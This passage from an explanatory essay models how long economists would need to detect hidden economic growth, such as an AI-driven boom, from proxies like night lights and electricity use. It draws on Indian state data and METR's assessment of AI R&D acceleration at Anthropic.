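| Past growth and night lights | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.20 |
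| Past growth, night lights and searches | 1.67 | 1.32 | 1.94 |

The full model cuts the error by 38% in Maharashtra, 54% in Karnataka and 62% in Gujarat, and most of the improvement comes from the night lights. Growth in light correlated with growth in output at 0.90 in Maharashtra, 0.79 in Karnataka and 0.66 in Gujarat. The correlation remained strong without the pandemic period.

These results are better than the international evidence on night lights would suggest, but they cover only three industrial states, which the researchers chose partly for the quality of their data. In an earlier presentation in *Bridging Data Gaps*, Ghosh, Singh and Kuruganti (2025) call the work a proof of concept. They report that the model got the direction of growth right 82% of the time in Maharashtra and Gujarat but only 63% in Karnataka, even though Karnataka had the smallest errors. An error of 1.3 points,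 though small, can make a modest acceleration look like a slowdown.

In the same presentation, the researchers tried leaving out farming, mining, public administration and some other services. Much of this activity probably adds little light, so leaving it out should have improved the estimates. The error fell from 1.67 to 1.45 points in Maharashtra but rose slightly in the other two states.

The model's main weakness for detecting hidden growth is that it predicts what statisticians will eventually publish. The researchers fit it to official figures, so it would miss growth that a state had always left out of its accounts, as would the China Cyclical Activity Tracker. It could still help if a state suddenly began concealing growth.

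The RBI also follows road-toll records and uses ship movements to get an early view of imports. Its deputy governor, Poonam Gupta, said in November 2026 that the bank checks such signals against official data, according to Makhana Mornings. That makes sense when official data are honestly reported but slow to arrive, but it offers much less protection against a government that publishes false figures.

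### A simple model of the delay

A short calculation illustrates how noisy data and a weak signal delay detection. Its inputs are round numbers, not estimates for a real country.

1. A government leaves h percentage points of growth out of its figures every year.
2. The boom leaves a fraction f of the physical trace that the same amount of growth usually leaves. The proxy therefore shows a gap of f × h points a year.
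3. The proxy's estimate for a single year is typically off by s points. If these errors are independent from year to year, the average over T years is typically off by s/√T.
4. Economists raise the alarm when the average gap is k times that typical error, which happens when fh = ks/√T.
5. Solving for T gives (ks/(fh))² years. The total delay is this plus the publication lag.

The table uses s = 3 and k = 2 and leaves out the publication lag. Its last column shows how much larger the economy would be by then than the official figures implied.

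| Hidden growth per year | Share of the usual trace | Visible gap per year | Years of data needed | Output missing from the official figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | All | 3 points | 4 | About 13% |
| 10 points | All | 10 points | 0.36 (about 4 months) | About 3.5% |
| 10 points | One-fifth | 2 points | 9 | About 136% |
| 10 points, doubling every year | One-fifth | 2, then 4, then 8 points | About 2.4 | About 50% |

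The last row comes from comparing the sum of the visible gaps with the noise, which accumulates as 3√T points over T years. The alarm threshold is twice the noise. After two years the gaps total 6 points and the threshold is 8.5. By the end of the third year they total 14 and the threshold is 10.4, so economists would detect the boom during that year. They would detect it much sooner than steady growth because it accelerates rapidly, but the economy would already be about 50% larger than its government admitted.

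The four-month result requires monthly or quarterly data whose errors average out within the year. With the annual lights series, economists could not detect even the most obvious boom until the data came out after the year ended.

Several of the assumptions are optimistic. Henderson and colleagues' variances imply that an estimate from night lights is typically off by about 1.4 points a year even after averaging over 13 years. If the yearly errors were independent, a single year's estimate would typically be off by about 1.4 × √13, or 5 points. Raising s from 3 to 5 lengthens the delay from nine years to 25.

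The threshold of two standard errors is also low. If economists tested 180 honest countries once, noise alone would make about four of them appear to be hiding growth. Raising the threshold to three standard errors would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but it would multiply every delay by 2.25, turning nine years into 20. Even at the end of the calculated delay, the measured gap has only about a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold, because noise is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it.

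The model also assumes that economists know exactly what the proxy would show without a boom. If they have to estimate this from B earlier years in the same country, the typical error is s√(1/T + 1/B). With ten earlier years, the nine-year delay becomes 90 years. With only one, they could never detect a gap smaller than six points. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a similar difficulty in measuring AI progress. One benchmark had only about a year of data from before a new type of model appeared, which left little power to detect a change of pace.

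### Why the trace matters more than the sensor

In the formula, halving the noise shortens the delay as much as doubling the trace does. But better satellites can remove only part of the noise, because the rest comes from weather, new street lamps and changes in what an economy produces. If the sensor causes half of the variance, a perfect sensor would reduce s from 3 to about 2.1 points and the delay from nine years to 4.5. If the same boom left its full trace, it could be detected with the old sensor in four months.

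Faster publication helps even less, and no improvement to a proxy can reveal a boom that leaves no trace in it. Replacing annual night-light data with images that arrive in three hours saves about five months, which matters a great deal for a boom in factories but very little for one that takes nine years to detect.

The value of f depends on the check as well as on the boom. In 2025, OpenAI used about six times as much electricity per dollar of revenue as the American economy used per dollar of GDP. Sales of AI services could therefore have an f of about 6 in electricity data and close to zero in night lights. In electricity data, f could be much lower for a boom among businesses that use AI. In the earlier example of a law firm, $1,000 of AI produced $20,000 of extra work. If the firm's offices used no more power than before, f would be 6/20, or about 0.3. In China, where the economy uses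 much more electricity per dollar, the same calculation gives about 0.08. One-fifth is therefore a plausible value for a boom in office work, although it could be several times higher or lower.

### What shortens or lengthens the delay

Combining several independent proxies can make up for the faint trace an expansion leaves in each. If four proxies are equally noisy and have unrelated errors, averaging them divides the detection delay by four, so nine years becomes 2.25. But proxies often share errors. For example, a cold winter raises both electricity use and coal freight. If half of each proxy's error variance is common to all four, the delay falls only to 5.6 years, and even an unlimited number of such proxies could not bring it below 4.5.

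Physical expansion also speeds up detection. People who get rich from software may build houses, and their companies may build offices and data centres. If this construction made the trace one-half instead of one-fifth from the start, the delay would fall from nine years to about 17 months.

A leak can reveal the boom before statistics do. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone reveals it convincingly, the chance that nobody does so in the nine years before the statistical alarm is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so a leak would probably come first. Hidden weapons programmes suggest that the time to discovery can vary widely. The scale of Germany's Panther production stayed hidden for about a year, and the scale of a Soviet uranium plant's power supply stayed hidden for about 12 years.

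A government can lengthen the delay by withholding data. If it left outsiders with two independent proxies instead of four, the delay would double from 2.25 years to 4.5. Data released quickly are also less useful than their release dates suggest. Raj Bhagat Palanichamy, a remote-sensing analyst, said in BloombergQuint's *The Story Of India’s Slowing Economy... In Night Lights* that vegetation and clouds cause seasonal swings in night lights, so long-term trends are more reliable than quarterly changes.

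A plausible innocent explanation can delay detection by more years than any of these factors. Suppose the proxy is electricity, the visible gap is two percentage points a year, and families are switching to electric cars and heaters. If economists reasonably attribute one of the two points to that switch, only one point remains unexplained, and detection takes 36 years instead of nine. In China, outside estimates of growth already differ by about two points a year, so a gap of that size might not look unusual.

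### Noticing a boom and identifying AI as its cause

Economists who detect hidden growth still have to work out what caused it. A country's lights and electricity use could rise because of AI, an economic recovery, a mining project or a new power station. A recent attempt to measure AI's effect inside a single company shows how hard it can be to identify the cause, even with privileged access.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. It estimated that, on tasks whose answers can be checked, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean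 hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

METR was even less certain about the cause. It thought AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, although other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. In informal polls, some staff estimated a speed-up as high as 12-fold, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them carefully.

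The public learned of METR's findings on 5 November 2026, about 13 months after the acceleration began, and saw only part of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so publishing everything might not have settled the argument.

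Anthropic's safety policy separates detecting an acceleration from attributing it to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires progress to be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

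There was a similar disagreement about Anthropic's models from July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data, whereas an economist studying a secretive country from outside would have far less information.

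Studies of tariff evasion suggest how outsiders might tell whether AI is behind a hidden boom. Fisman and Wei learned more from comparing heavily and lightly taxed products than from the total gap in the trade records. If AI were driving the boom, the unexplained growth should be largest in the industries and regions that use AI most, and it should follow the arrival of servers or a new model. This pattern would help distinguish an AI boom from a good harvest or a construction boom, which should show up elsewhere. It would not prove that AI caused the growth, since fast-growing businesses may also adopt AI sooner.

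### Set against the pace of AI progress

AI systems can change a great deal while economists wait for data. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

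At that pace, time horizons become about 1.5 times as long in the two months before India publishes its quarterly GDP, and 32 times as long in the 18 months before some Indian states' output figures appear. They would grow more than 250-fold during the 2.4 years that the accelerating boom in the illustration goes undetected. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier version of the data, estimated progress at about tenfold a year, also a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

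The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

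Doubling the length of the tasks a model can handle does not double an economy's output. The fastest gains are in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use those checks to train the next model. Epoch AI cautions that gains in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

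Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in practice and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work improved as fast as the benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would put it about five doublings, or 18 months, behind them. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

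Work that AI cannot do also limits output. Suppose AI makes 30% of a company's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The work then takes 73% of the original time (70% + 3%), so the company can produce 37% more. If AI did its part instantly, the gain would be only 43%. Companies must also reorganise their work, find customers for the extra output and, in many industries, wait for buildings and machines.

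Hidden growth may therefore start slowly even if AI is improving very fast, and slow growth is much harder to detect. In the illustration, one percentage point of hidden growth a year that left one-fifth of the usual trace would take 900 years to detect. A state or company could gain far more capable AI in the early years of such a boom without giving economists who track its output any statistical reason to suspect it.
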